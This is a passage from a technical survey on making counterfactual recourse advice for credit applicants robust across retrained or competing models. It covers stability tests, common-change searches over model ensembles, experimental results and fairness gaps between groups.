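With p = 0.5, training three replacements instead of one raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%. But this calculation is for one person, and a bank that has advised thousands of people has to find a single model that keeps all of their advice valid. The best replacement for one applicant may invalidate the advice given to another. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the theory of robust recourse has always treated each individual separately.

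### When a candidate fails on its own model

The method assumes that each candidate is valid for the model it came from. The nearest-neighbour search used in the experiments guarantees this, but many other search methods do not. For example, a search that follows a model's gradient can stop at a point where the decision hasn't changed.

If we apply the published rules to such a candidate anyway, the candidate and its model both attack and support each other. Because the model attacks something that supports it, the model counts as attacking itself and can't belong to any conflict-free set. This would exclude the model from the decision because a search algorithm failed.

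A ranking makes the consequences worse. Suppose the higher-ranked of two disagreeing models is excluded because its candidate is invalid. That model still attacks the lower-ranked one, which can't attack back, so neither can be selected. The method then returns nothing, although it is supposed to guarantee a non-empty result.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits which search methods a lender can use. They suggest removing the support between a model and its failed candidate, or replacing it with an attack, and leave the details to future work. Without the support, the model could take part in the decision without contributing advice, but the selection would no longer be coherent in their sense. A simpler fix is to test each candidate on its own model first and repeat the search, perhaps with a different method, whenever the test fails.

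## Whether realistic or high-confidence counterfactuals transfer better

Voting and argumentative ensembling both need several trained models. A lender with only one can't test its advice on a future replacement, but it can pick a counterfactual that seems likely to work on the replacement too. It might choose one well past the decision boundary, one with a high score, or one that resembles real data. Researchers often treat these three properties as one, although a counterfactual can have any of them without the other two.

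### Distance, confidence and realism

Many classifiers give a score between 0 and 1 and approve at 0.5 or more. In a logistic regression, a standard linear model, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·x − t,

and the distance to the boundary is |s| / |w|. A counterfactual with s = 0.4 gets a score of 0.60. If we multiply the weights and t by ten, s becomes 4 and the score rises to 0.98, but the boundary and every decision stay the same. A high score therefore suggests a large margin only in comparison with other points on the same model.

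A counterfactual's distance from the boundary also differs from its cost, which is its distance from the applicant. If the applicant starts far from the boundary, a counterfactual that only just reaches it has a high cost but no margin.

A realistic counterfactual may have neither a high score nor a large margin, since a real record can lie right beside the decision boundary. A counterfactual can also transfer without being realistic. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) give the example of a loan applicant who is exceptionally good at everything. Most models would accept this applicant, even if nobody in the data resembles them.

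### Sparse and data-supported counterfactuals

Pawelczyk and colleagues divide search methods into those that look for sparse counterfactuals and those that look for data-supported ones. A sparse counterfactual is the least-cost change that leads to acceptance. A data-supported counterfactual is the least-cost accepted point where real data occur, meaning where the data's probability density is above zero. For a fixed classifier, the data-supported counterfactual can never cost less than the sparse one, because it is chosen from a subset of the same points.

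They also prove that it costs at most twice as much, under strong assumptions. Let x be the applicant, s the sparse counterfactual and r the realistic point nearest to s. The route from x to r is no longer than the route through s:

distance(x, r) ≤ distance(x, s) + distance(s, r).

The applicant is a real person, so x is a realistic point, and r is at least as close to s as x is. Both terms on the right are therefore at most the sparse cost. The proof assumes that the generative model can produce exactly the points where real data occur. It also assumes that the classifier accepts r, but it may not. Suppose all real incomes are between 20 and 30 or between 60 and 70, and the classifier approves anyone who earns at least 31. For an applicant who earns 30, the sparse change costs 1. The realistic income nearest to 31 is the applicant's own, which the classifier rejects, so the data-supported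 change has to reach 60 and costs 30.

Their experiment compared three methods on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. Two of the methods were sparse: GrowingSpheres, and an integer-programming method for linear classifiers. The third used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs it. This method searched the compressed versions for a realistic record that the classifier accepts. They tested the advice on other classifiers of the same type whose error was within five percentage points, and also transferred it between linear models and random forests.

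The data-supported advice transferred more often in almost every comparison. It did slightly worse only on HELOC, when advice generated for a random forest was tested on linear models. It also required larger changes and moved people towards applicants whom the classifier had correctly accepted. Because the experiment varied realism, the size of the changes and probably distance from the boundary all at once, we can't tell which of them helped.

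One rejected applicant in the data had three payments 30–59 days late and four more than 90 days late. The integer-programming method recommended one fewer payment 30–59 days late but two more 60–89 days late. GrowingSpheres recommended −0.13 real-estate loans. The autoencoder recommended no late payments, which makes a far more sensible record. But applicants can't undo past late payments, so a counterfactual can describe a realistic record and still be impossible to follow.

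Pawelczyk and colleagues also bound the size of the change needed to satisfy two classifiers at once, but they leave open how to find the smallest change that transfers.

### Removing one training record

A year later, Black and colleagues tested data-supported methods on neural networks, alongside the three plain methods that had failed so often under new seeds. For each dataset, they also trained a second group of 100 networks, each with the base network's initial weights but without one randomly chosen training record. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of counterfactuals that failed after the removal of one record, and the second is the share that failed under a new seed.

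| Dataset | Straight-line distance | Van Looveren and Klaise | Autoencoder | Stable neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% / 56% | 25% / 40% | 20% / 35% | 0% / 6% |
| Seizure | 64% / 77% | 48% / 54% | 16% / 11% | 2% / 13% |
| Cardiotocography | 48% / 49% | 11% / 18% | 0% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% / 30% | 26% / 25% | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| HELOC | 55% / 61% | 25% / 34% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
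| Taiwanese credit default | 27% / 72% | 29% / 53% | 2% / 20% | 0% / 4% |

One missing record could invalidate between a quarter and two-thirds of the straight-line counterfactuals. The two data-supported methods, in the middle columns, usually did better, but a new seed still invalidated 35% of the autoencoder's counterfactuals on German Credit.

A counterfactual's cost was a poor predictor of its failure rate. In regressions by Black and colleagues, cost explained 17% of the variation on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the regressions compare different people. An applicant who starts far from the boundary has a high-cost counterfactual even if it only just crosses the boundary, so we would expect a weak relationship even for linear models.

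On the Taiwanese data, the straight-line search produced changes with an average length of 2.65, compared with 0.75 for the widening-radius search, so it evidently missed the closest points. Yet its longer changes failed three times as often as the shorter ones under a new seed. A longer change helps only if it leads away from every nearby part of the network's boundary.

Their remedy, stable neighbour search, looks for a point where the score is high and changes slowly. The idea comes from a theorem about networks that differ only in their final layer. If the output is insensitive to small changes in the input, the theorem limits how much the network's gradients, and so the nearby boundary, can shift. It doesn't limit how often a counterfactual fails, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

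The search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and finds the point x′ within a fixed radius that maximises

∫₀¹ score(u·x′) du.

This is the average score along the straight line from the point where every feature is zero to x′. All candidates share this starting point, so a high average requires the score to rise early and stay high, which tends to put x′ on a plateau. However, the zero point is chosen for convenience, and measuring the features from a different zero could change the result.

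Starting from the straight-line counterfactuals, the method reduced failures to at most 13%. Its changes were shorter than the autoencoder's on four of the six datasets. But on HELOC it increased the average change from 0.11 to 1.71, so applicants would have to change much more to get a counterfactual that is less likely to fail.

### Averaging the score over a neighbourhood

Stable neighbour search needs gradients, and ensembles of decision trees don't have useful ones because their scores jump from one value to another. Dutta and colleagues designed a measure for such models that needs only their scores. It draws K random points around a counterfactual x′ from a normal distribution and computes

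stability(x′) = average score of the K points − standard deviation of their scores.

They used 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 0.1, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. With only four points, each scoring 0.9, the stability would be 0.9. If three scored 1.0 and the fourth scored 0.2, the scores would average 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the stability would be only 0.45. The second counterfactual might have a perfect score itself, even though the score drops sharply nearby.

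A counterfactual passes the test if its stability is at least a chosen threshold τ. The RobX method tests a counterfactual produced by any other method. If the counterfactual fails, RobX finds nearby real records that the model accepts and that pass the test. It then moves the counterfactual step by step towards each record until the counterfactual passes, and returns the result closest to the original input.

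The accompanying guarantee covers only the real records that pass, which Dutta and colleagues call conservative counterfactuals. It assumes that the replacement models' average score at such a record is above the record's stability, and that the standard deviation of their scores there is at most V. Then, for τ above 0.5,

probability that a replacement rejects the record ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

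With τ = 0.8, the bound is 10% when V = 0.1 but 50% when V = 0.3, which is nearly useless. A lender can't learn V from a single model, and if it trained replacements to estimate V, it could test the advice on them directly. The bound also applies only to one randomly chosen replacement. If each of five replacements has a 10% chance of rejecting the record, the chance that at least one rejects it could be as high as 50%.

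Their experiments are useful because they vary confidence and realism separately. They trained XGBoost models, which are tree ensembles, on half the training data, then trained replacements on the other half with slightly different settings. The table gives results for HELOC, with cost measured in the L1 norm. The last column comes from an outlier detector that gives each point +1 if it looks typical of the data and −1 if it doesn't.

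| Counterfactual | Cost | Still valid | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest change found | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| Closest with a score above 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | −0.01 |
| Closest with a score above 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | −0.70 |
| Nearest accepted record | 0.96 | 35.1% | 0.81 |
| Nearest accepted record that passes the test | 1.89 | 100% | 0.81 |
| RobX, starting from the closest change | 1.52 | 100% | 0.91 |

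Realism alone did little to keep counterfactuals valid. The nearest accepted record required more than four times as much change as the closest counterfactual and was only slightly more likely to stay valid. Requiring a score above 0.7 took less change than using the nearest accepted record and made counterfactuals far more likely to stay valid, but they described people unlike those in the data. On German Credit, only 84% of the counterfactuals stayed valid even when the required score was 0.8.

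These tests varied the data and the settings but not the random seed. *Don't Explain Noise* points out that the XGBoost models in them were trained without randomness, so the results don't cover multiplicity caused by randomness in training.

### The version for neural networks

Hamman and colleagues adapted the measure to neural networks. Let m be the original network, and let γ be a limit on how steeply any possible network's score can change with distance. For k random points xᵢ around x′,

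stability(x′) = average of [ m(xᵢ) − γ · distance(x′, xᵢ) ].

If a replacement gives xᵢ a certain score, its score at x′ can't be lower by more than γ times the distance between them. The measure subtracts this largest possible drop from each neighbour's score. The guarantee is that a replacement M satisfies

M(x′) ≥ stability(x′) − ε

with probability at least 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²)), where γ_m is the steepness limit for the original network, σ is the spread of the random points and ε is a chosen allowance for error. If the stability minus ε is at least 0.5, the replacement very probably accepts the counterfactual.

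With 1,000 points, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and both steepness limits equal to 1, the chance of failure is less than one in a billion. However, the theorem assumes that every possible replacement's average score around x′ is within ε/2 of the original network's. This excludes any replacement that scores that neighbourhood very differently, which is the kind an applicant should worry about. The probability reflects only the risk of an unlucky random sample, so drawing more points doesn't make the assumption true.

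The measure is also very strict. With twenty features and σ = 0.1, the random points are on average about 0.44 from x′. If γ is 1, a neighbourhood where every score is 1.0 has a stability of only 0.56, and subtracting ε = 0.1 brings it below 0.5.

In practice, Hamman and colleagues replace the steepness penalty with the observed difference |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|. This version equals the counterfactual's own score minus twice the average amount by which its neighbours' scores fall below it. It doesn't have the same guarantee.

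They compared it with a plain score requirement on German Credit. With a threshold of 0.9 and changes measured by straight-line distance, 71% of the counterfactuals chosen by score alone stayed valid under new seeds, compared with 89% of those chosen by the relaxed measure. But the relaxed measure can never exceed the score, so the same threshold is stricter and leads to longer changes, 0.91 on average instead of 0.76. When a lower threshold reduced the relaxed measure's average distance to 0.76, only 67% stayed valid, so much of its apparent advantage came from making longer changes.

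For each of five datasets, the same study tested the nearest accepted record on 50 networks with new seeds. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, with the average L1 distance in brackets.

| Dataset | Least-cost search | Nearest accepted record | Nearest record that passes the relaxed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38.8% (0.40) | 51.1% (1.91) | 84.0% (2.50) |
| German Credit | 58.8% (1.42) | 95.3% (7.05) | 100% (10.13) |
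| Cardiotocography | 74.6% (0.21) | 70.5% (0.39) | 100% (2.22) |
| Taiwanese credit default | 38.4% (3.95) | 53.5% (5.80) | 98.8% (6.89) |
| Adult | 80.8% (0.12) | 81.0% (2.16) | 99.2% (3.25) |

Using a real record as the counterfactual helped a lot on German Credit but not at all on Cardiotocography or Adult, where it required changes 18 times as large as the least-cost search did. On three of the five datasets the changes were more than twice as large, so the factor-of-two bound is a poor guide to how much applicants would have to change. Adding the stability test helped on every dataset. Even a real record may not be typical, since the outlier detector classified about two-thirds of the selected records on Cardiotocography as unusual.

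### A realistic, confident point that another model rejects

A counterfactual can have all three properties and still fail on an equally accurate model. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past records, of which 20 belong to self-employed people with high incomes and short credit histories. Ten of the 20 repaid their loans and ten defaulted. Models f and g make the same decisions about the other 980 people, but f gives all 20 a score of 0.95 and g gives them 0.05. Each model is wrong about ten of the 20, so the two are equally accurate.

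Suppose f's advice to a rejected applicant leads to one of these 20 records. Model g rejects this point even though it is real and has a high score. It does so even if the point is far from f's boundary, with a stability close to 0.95, which can happen when nobody else in the data resembles the group.

The assumptions behind both guarantees rule out g as a likely replacement because its scores for the group are so different from f's, but equal accuracy alone does not rule it out. Requiring calibrated scores within the group would exclude both models, since a calibrated model would give these people scores of about 0.5 and so would not be confident about them, as f is.

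If all 20 had repaid, g would make 20 errors in the group and f none, a difference of two percentage points. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of one point would then exclude g, unless g made up for at least ten of those errors elsewhere. Real data therefore protect a counterfactual when they include many similar records with the same outcome. A single matching record protects it very little, because a model that gets that record wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A lender who wants to guard against models like g, without assuming they don't exist, has to search the Rashomon set itself, as Turbal and colleagues do.

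### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence supports the stability test much more than realism alone. In an example from *RobustX* (2025), a software library for comparing these methods, the nearest accepted records were all valid for the original network, but only 51.6% were certain to stay valid under every change to its weights within a set limit. This is a worst-case test, so ordinary retraining might invalidate fewer.

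Kostrzewa and Zięba included the nearest accepted record and RobX in their 2026 benchmark. Across the eight kinds of model change, the nearest record stayed valid an average of 95% of the time on Breast Cancer and 82–86% on the other three datasets. These rates are much higher than the 35% and 51% from the earlier HELOC tests, but the averages include some very mild changes.

RobX's threshold was set at the median stability of real records in the accepted class, without looking at any replacement model. Its counterfactuals stayed valid at least 99.4% of the time for every dataset and every kind of change. On HELOC they were only 12% further from the applicant than the nearest record, yet validity rose from 83% to almost 100%. A stricter threshold increased the distance by another 43% with no noticeable gain in validity.

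The benchmark also confirms that longer changes aren't always more likely to stay valid. On HELOC, APΔS, which tests candidates against small random changes to the network's weights, found shorter changes than the Wachter method, and 95% of them stayed valid, compared with 52% for Wachter. But on Breast Cancer, only 11% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid under a new seed.

RobX depends heavily on its threshold. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) chose the lowest threshold, starting from 0.5, at which RobX found a valid counterfactual for everyone in a validation sample. They also tested a method that optimizes only for closeness and realism, using a model of the data's density. The table shows how often the counterfactuals stayed valid after the researchers added new data to the training set and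 retrained the classifier.

| | Realism only | RobX, lowest threshold | RobX, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Diabetes | 87% | 86% | 100% |
| Neural network, HELOC | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, Diabetes | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Logistic regression, HELOC | 42% | 43% | 100% |

Both realism and the weak stability test did surprisingly badly on logistic regression, which has the simplest possible boundary. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute RobX's inconsistent results to poorly calibrated scores, which would make a fixed threshold mean different things on different models. The highest usable threshold mostly solved the problem, but on HELOC it raised the average L1 cost for logistic regression from 1.3 to 4.7. When they trained the replacement logistic regressions only on separate data from the same source, 26% of the high-threshold counterfactuals on Diabetes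 still failed.

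## Finding one change that every listed model accepts

A lender with several competing models can search directly for a change that all of them accept, instead of choosing among candidates generated for one model each. The problem is to

find the x′ that minimises cost(x, x′), subject to every listed model accepting x′.

A change that every model accepts can't be smaller than the largest change required by any single model, since it has to satisfy that model too. In the two-model linear example, the applicant at (3, 3) was 1.342 from each boundary. The smallest change that satisfies both models moves the applicant to (4, 4), a distance of 1.414, which is about 5% more.

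The extra cost depends on the angle between the models' weights. If two linear models' boundaries are both at distance d from the applicant and the angle between their weights is θ, the least-cost common change has length

d / cos(θ/2).

At 37 degrees, the angle in the example, this is 1.05 times d. It is 1.15 times d at 60 degrees and 1.41 times d at 90 degrees. It becomes very large only when the models nearly oppose each other, reaching 11.5 times d at 170 degrees.

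If the models' requirements conflict completely, there may be no change, however large, that they all accept. Suppose one model accepts only incomes of at least 5 and another accepts only incomes of at most 4. Both reject an applicant whose income is 4.5, and there is no income that both accept.

Three models can have no common change even when every pair has one. Let the models' scores be a, b and −a − b, and let each model accept scores of at least 1. Any two scores can reach 1 together, but the three always add to 0, so they can't all reach 1. Immutable features and limits on the size of a change rule out common changes in many more cases.

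### Joining the networks into one

Leofante and colleagues, who ran the German Credit test, also proposed a way to find a common change for neural networks. The networks must all agree on the original input and must all change their decision, so the method looks for an all–all counterfactual.

Their method joins n networks of the same shape into one large "product network". The networks receive the same input and run side by side without affecting one another. Each has two outputs, one for each decision, and the larger output determines the decision. Some extra layers then compare these outputs. For network j, let eⱼ be the amount by which the output for the original decision exceeds the other output, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The product network computes

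v = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − eⱼ).

The value v is zero only if every eⱼ is zero, so that no network still favours the original decision. If two of three networks have switched and the third favours the original decision by 0.3, then v = 1 − (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.1. Further outputs detect exact ties, which Leofante and colleagues don't count as a change of decision.

The question about many networks thus becomes whether a single network has an input within the allowed distance that gives v = 0 without ties. Existing tools for verifying neural networks can answer questions of this kind.

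Deciding whether a common change exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Once we fix whether each ReLU unit is on or off, every network becomes linear, and checking whether a suitable point exists is easy. The difficulty is the number of on–off patterns. A network with two hidden layers of ten units has 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, and 50 such networks together have 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

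The proof of hardness uses a result about a single network, so finding an ordinary counterfactual for one network is already NP-complete. Adding models makes the problem larger, but it remains NP-complete. The same holds for any mixture of models whose scores are piecewise linear.

Leofante and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit's state. The solver can discard large groups of patterns of states without trying each one, and it returns the common change with the smallest L1 distance. The table gives the average distance for networks that differed only in their random seed. The single-network column comes from Van Looveren and Klaise's method.

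| Dataset | Average accuracy | One network | Two networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 72% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| no2 | 52% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The solver found a common change for every input tested. Leofante and colleagues describe the increase in the size of the change as slight, which fits German Credit but not the other two datasets, where five networks required 42% and 185% more change than one. These figures probably understate the increase, because the single-network method may have made larger changes than necessary. It must have done so on German Credit, where its changes were larger than those found for two networks, since the smallest change for one network can't be larger than the smallest change for two.

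We can learn little from the no2 results about competing models that a lender might use. The networks were only 52% accurate, barely better than chance. They also disagreed so often that Leofante and colleagues could find only 22 inputs on which all five agreed, compared with 50 on each of the other datasets. The average size of the change for five networks is therefore based on fewer inputs than the average for two.

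On German Credit, the common changes were cheap but often unrealistic. An outlier detector classified almost half of them as unusual.

Leofante and colleagues also ran the solver on larger sets of German Credit networks. The solver took about 12 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find a change that worked for 50 of them. That is fast enough for a lender, but these networks had only 20 hidden units each, and the time could be very different for larger networks.

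### A bound on the cost for two classifiers

Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the average cost of a common change for two classifiers, f and g. Let f(x) and g(x) be scores measured from the threshold, so that a negative score means rejection, and call the distance below zero the shortfall. In the simplest version of the bound, they assume that there is a constant α such that

distance to the nearest point both accept ≤ α × the larger of the two shortfalls.

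The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, which is how disagreement between the classifiers enters the bound. Averaged over everyone whom at least one classifier rejects, it becomes

average cost ≤ α · (B_f + B_g + average of |f(x) − g(x)|).

The term B_f depends on f alone. Let π be the share of the people f rejects who would in fact have repaid. Let m be the largest shortfall among everyone f rejects, u the average shortfall among those who would have repaid, and v the average among those who would not. Then

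B_f = 2πm − πu + (1 − π)v,

and B_g is the same expression for g. A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't appear, because only its treatment of the people it rejects matters.

The last term in the bound measures how differently the two classifiers score these people. If f scores an applicant 1 below the threshold and g scores them 5 below, the disagreement is 4, and a change that only makes up the shortfall under f will leave them well short under g. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the term as zero wherever both classifiers reject, but classifiers that make the same decision can still give different scores.

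This term doesn't measure whether the classifiers require different changes. In the linear example, both models put the applicant 3 below the threshold, so their disagreement is zero, yet each rejects the other's nearest counterfactual. The bound accounts for their different directions only through α, which has to be at least 0.47 here, compared with 0.45 for either model alone. For nearly opposed models α would be very large, and if no common change existed, no value of α would work. The bound therefore assumes that the two accepted regions overlap somewhere within reach, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

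### Minimising the worst model's loss

A search for the least-cost common change gives an applicant nothing useful if the answer is unaffordable or doesn't exist. Jabbari starts from the budget δ instead, and looks for the affordable change that does best under the least favourable model:

minimise the largest of ℓ(h₁(x′)), …, ℓ(hₙ(x′)), subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ δ.

Here hᵢ(x′) is model i's score between 0 and 1, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the score rises, such as (1 − score)². Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest score, so if some allowed change satisfies every model, an exact solution will too. The models can be of different kinds because the method compares only their losses.

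Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, treats the problem as a game between a player who chooses the change and an opponent who chooses how much weight each model gets:

1. Give each of the n models a weight of 1/n.
2. Find the affordable change that minimises the weighted sum of the losses.
3. Increase the weights of the models with the highest losses, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.

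The update in step 3 is

new wᵢ = wᵢ · e^(ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · e^(ηℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ is model i's loss on the latest change and η controls how quickly the weights move. Suppose two models start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 0.6, and η = 1. The new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62, so the next change will favour the second model more. If that goes too far and the first model's loss rises, the weight moves back.

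Jabbari measures progress by a gap, the total amount by which the two players could still improve their results if each changed strategy while the other's stayed the same. If every loss is between 0 and B, and η is (1/B)√(ln n / T), then

gap ≤ 2B √(ln n / T) + ε̄,

where ε̄ is the average error in step 2. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, by only a third when the list goes from 6 to 24. But it also shrinks slowly with the number of rounds. With 24 models, B = 1 and no error in step 2, it is still 0.11 after 1,000 rounds, and it takes about 500,000 rounds to reach the experiments' target of 0.005.

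The advice settled much sooner than the bound suggests. In 132 of 135 configurations outside the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the same share of changes satisfied every model after 200 rounds as after 1,000. A small gap doesn't imply that every model accepts the change, because there may be no change within the budget that they all accept.

### Why non-convex models weaken the guarantee

The bound applies to the T changes as a whole, as if the applicant picked one at random, but an applicant needs a single change. If the losses are convex, meaning that the loss at an average of several points is never more than the average of their losses, the algorithm can return the average of the T changes with the same guarantee.

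Neural networks and decision trees generally have non-convex losses. Jabbari gives an example with two possible changes and two models. The first change has a loss of 0 under one model and 1 under the other, and the second change has the reverse. If the applicant tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected loss is 0.5 under each model, and no one can improve on that. The gap is zero, so the algorithm has converged perfectly. But whichever change the coin selects has a loss of 1, the worst possible, under one of the models.

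Step 2 is also a problem because the bound includes the average error of its searches. For neural networks, Jabbari uses a local search that can stop at a change far from the best one, with no measure of how far, so the guarantee contains an unknown term. For trees, a mixed-integer solver gives a limit on its error even when it runs out of time, although the limit may be loose. ORPM then returns the best single change it has seen instead of an average.

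The guarantee holds for linear models, but the game is hardly necessary for them because, as Jabbari points out, maximising the lowest score is then a standard convex problem that existing solvers can handle directly. The algorithm is most useful for the models where its theory is weakest, so its use on those models has to be justified by experiments.

Those experiments are fairly encouraging. Jabbari compared ORPM with an adaptation of Leofante and colleagues' exact search, which was limited to 60 seconds, on sets of 12 networks. On five datasets, the two methods found a change that all 12 networks accept equally often. On Give Me Some Credit, at the smaller of two budgets, ORPM succeeded for 90% of people and the exact search for 60%. An exact method with unlimited time can't find fewer solutions, so the time limit must account for the difference.

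### Strict models or conflicting models

Requiring one change that satisfies every model can exclude people for two reasons. A person may be unable to satisfy some model within their budget, or may be able to satisfy each model separately but not all of them with the same change. Jabbari distinguishes these reasons by comparing three success rates under the same budget: the average for one model at a time, the share of people who could satisfy every model using a different change for each, and the share who could satisfy every model with one change.

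The table gives the results for German Credit at a budget of 2, measured as straight-line distance after scaling each feature by its standard deviation. It covers people whom at least half of the models rejected.

| | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one model | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Every model, separate changes | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| Every model, one common change | 57.2% | 53.4% |
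| Found by ORPM | 57.1% | 53.4% |

For the linear models, success falls mostly because some people cannot satisfy at least one model within their budget, rather than because the models give conflicting advice. Requiring people to be able to satisfy every model separately lowers success by 28 percentage points, and requiring them to do it with one change lowers it by only another 7. The failures are concentrated in the same people. If 7.5% of people had failed to satisfy each model, independently of the other models, only about 15% could have satisfied all 24.

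The trees show the opposite pattern. Almost everyone could satisfy each tree separately, but requiring one common change lowered success by 41 points. This is probably because a small tree tests only a few features, so one tree may accept an applicant who crosses a threshold in one feature while another requires a change in a different feature. Suppose four trees each require a change of 1 in a different feature, and the budget is 2. Each change is well within the budget, but the combined change has a size of √4 = 2, which uses all of it, and a fifth such tree would push the total over.

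A larger budget of money or effort solves most of the problem on this dataset. At a budget of 5, ORPM found a change that all 24 linear models accepted for 99.7% of people. Everyone had a change that all 12 trees accepted, though ORPM failed to find one for 1.6%. For 24 neural networks at a budget of 2, ORPM succeeded for 46% of people, but the solver could establish only that a common change existed for between 46% and 67%, so ORPM may have missed one for up to 21% of people.

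On other datasets, increasing the budget eventually helps little or not at all. With five trees trained on COMPAS, the success rate rose from 25% at a budget of 0.5 to 62.5% at a budget of 2, but doubling the budget from 5 to 10 raised it only from 76.5% to 78.5%. With 12 trees on ACSIncome, which uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the success rate stayed at 43.5% over the same range. For some of the people without a solution, there may be no change that every model accepts, whatever the budget, because the search holds features such as age and sex fixed. The solver may also have missed some solutions because of its time limits.

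Success also depends on which kinds of models are on the list. It was generally lower when Jabbari mixed linear models and neural networks than when all the models were of one kind. The accuracy requirement was also loose, since any model other than the trees could be up to five percentage points less accurate than a reference logistic regression. Jabbari also trained some models on only some of the features to make them more varied. A lender with a stricter standard might see less conflict among its models.

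### Who loses out

If a change that every listed model accepts becomes harder to find, the difficulty may increase much more for some groups than for others. Jabbari compared men with women on COMPAS and ACSIncome, and people under 40 with older people on German Credit and Give Me Some Credit.

The clearest gap appeared with 12 trees on Give Me Some Credit at a budget of 1. Younger people were less successful by 6.7 percentage points for the average single tree, by 26.9 points when they had to satisfy every tree but could use a different change for each, and by 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy them all. Here too, most of the increase comes from the strictest tree each person faces and very little from conflict between trees. The gap for a common change grew with the length of the list, from 16.4 points with 6 trees to 33.5 with 24.

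A larger budget doesn't reliably narrow such gaps. For 24 linear models on Give Me Some Credit, doubling the budget from 5 to 10 reduced the gap from 36.7 to 19.6 points. On COMPAS, doubling it from 1 to 2 increased the gap from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The groups can't differ much when the budget is so small that hardly anyone succeeds or so large that nearly everyone does. For 24 neural networks on Give Me Some Credit, only 10% of each group succeeded, so the gap was zero.

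These figures are too uncertain for precise comparisons because the confidence intervals are often wide and the neural-network results come from only four people in each of ten runs. The figures also don't show a cause. One possible explanation is that applicants can't change their age, so if a model scores younger people lower, they have to make larger changes to other features. Jabbari didn't test this explanation.

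Related evidence comes from lenders that deploy one model and later replace it. Across 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that stricter requirements for recourse to stay valid after such replacements widened disparities between groups. They argue that advice can be valid for more replacement models only if it leads people to parts of the data where favourable outcomes clearly dominate, which tend to reflect how the majority behaves. A member of a smaller group might have had an easier route to approval, but the data might contain too few similar people for many models to agree on it.

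### Settling for most of the models

Minimising the worst loss can produce bad advice when no feasible change satisfies every model. Suppose each of three models accepts a change if the loss, 1 minus the model's score, is at most 0.5. Change A has losses of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and change B has losses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Jabbari's criterion selects A because its worst loss is smaller, but all three models reject A, while two of them accept B.

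Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, propose a compromise between the average loss and the worst loss. Their measure, which comes from mathematical finance, is

risk = (1/θ) · ln( average of e^(θ × loss) ).

The exponential gives large losses extra influence, and θ controls how much. As θ approaches zero, the risk approaches the average loss, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst loss. The table shows the risk for the two changes above.

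| Measure | Change A | Change B | Better change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.67 | 0.37 | B |
| Risk with θ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | B |
| Risk with θ = 10 | 0.71 | 0.79 | A |
| Worst loss | 0.80 | 0.90 | A |

Noorani and colleagues look for the least-cost change that a chosen reference model accepts and whose risk is below a limit τ. This limit applies to losses, not to a count of models, so very high scores from some models can make up for a rejection by another. The parameter θ therefore doesn't strictly control what fraction of the models accept the change, although they describe it that way. With θ = 1 and τ = 0.5, for example, change B passes even though one model gives it a score of only 0.1.

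A low enough limit on the risk guarantees that every model accepts the change. With N equally weighted models, the worst loss is at most the risk plus (ln N)/θ. For 20 models and θ = 10, the second term is 0.30, so a limit of τ = 0.2 keeps every loss at or below 0.5, and every model accepts. With θ = 1, the second term is 3.0, which is too large for this bound to help. A limit of about 0.03 would still guarantee acceptance, because a single loss above 0.5 would push the risk above that limit even if the other 19 losses were zero. But that limit is extremely strict, since it also forces the average loss below about 0.03.

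The experiments used 20 networks for each dataset, each trained with a random part of the training data left out. The algorithm starts from an ordinary counterfactual for one network and adjusts it until the risk is below τ. It doesn't look for a smaller change that also passes, so the sizes below are not minimums. The results are for German Credit, with the size of a change measured in the L1 norm.

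| θ | τ | Average cost | Networks that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 1.0 | 1.11 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.20 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.39 | 100% |

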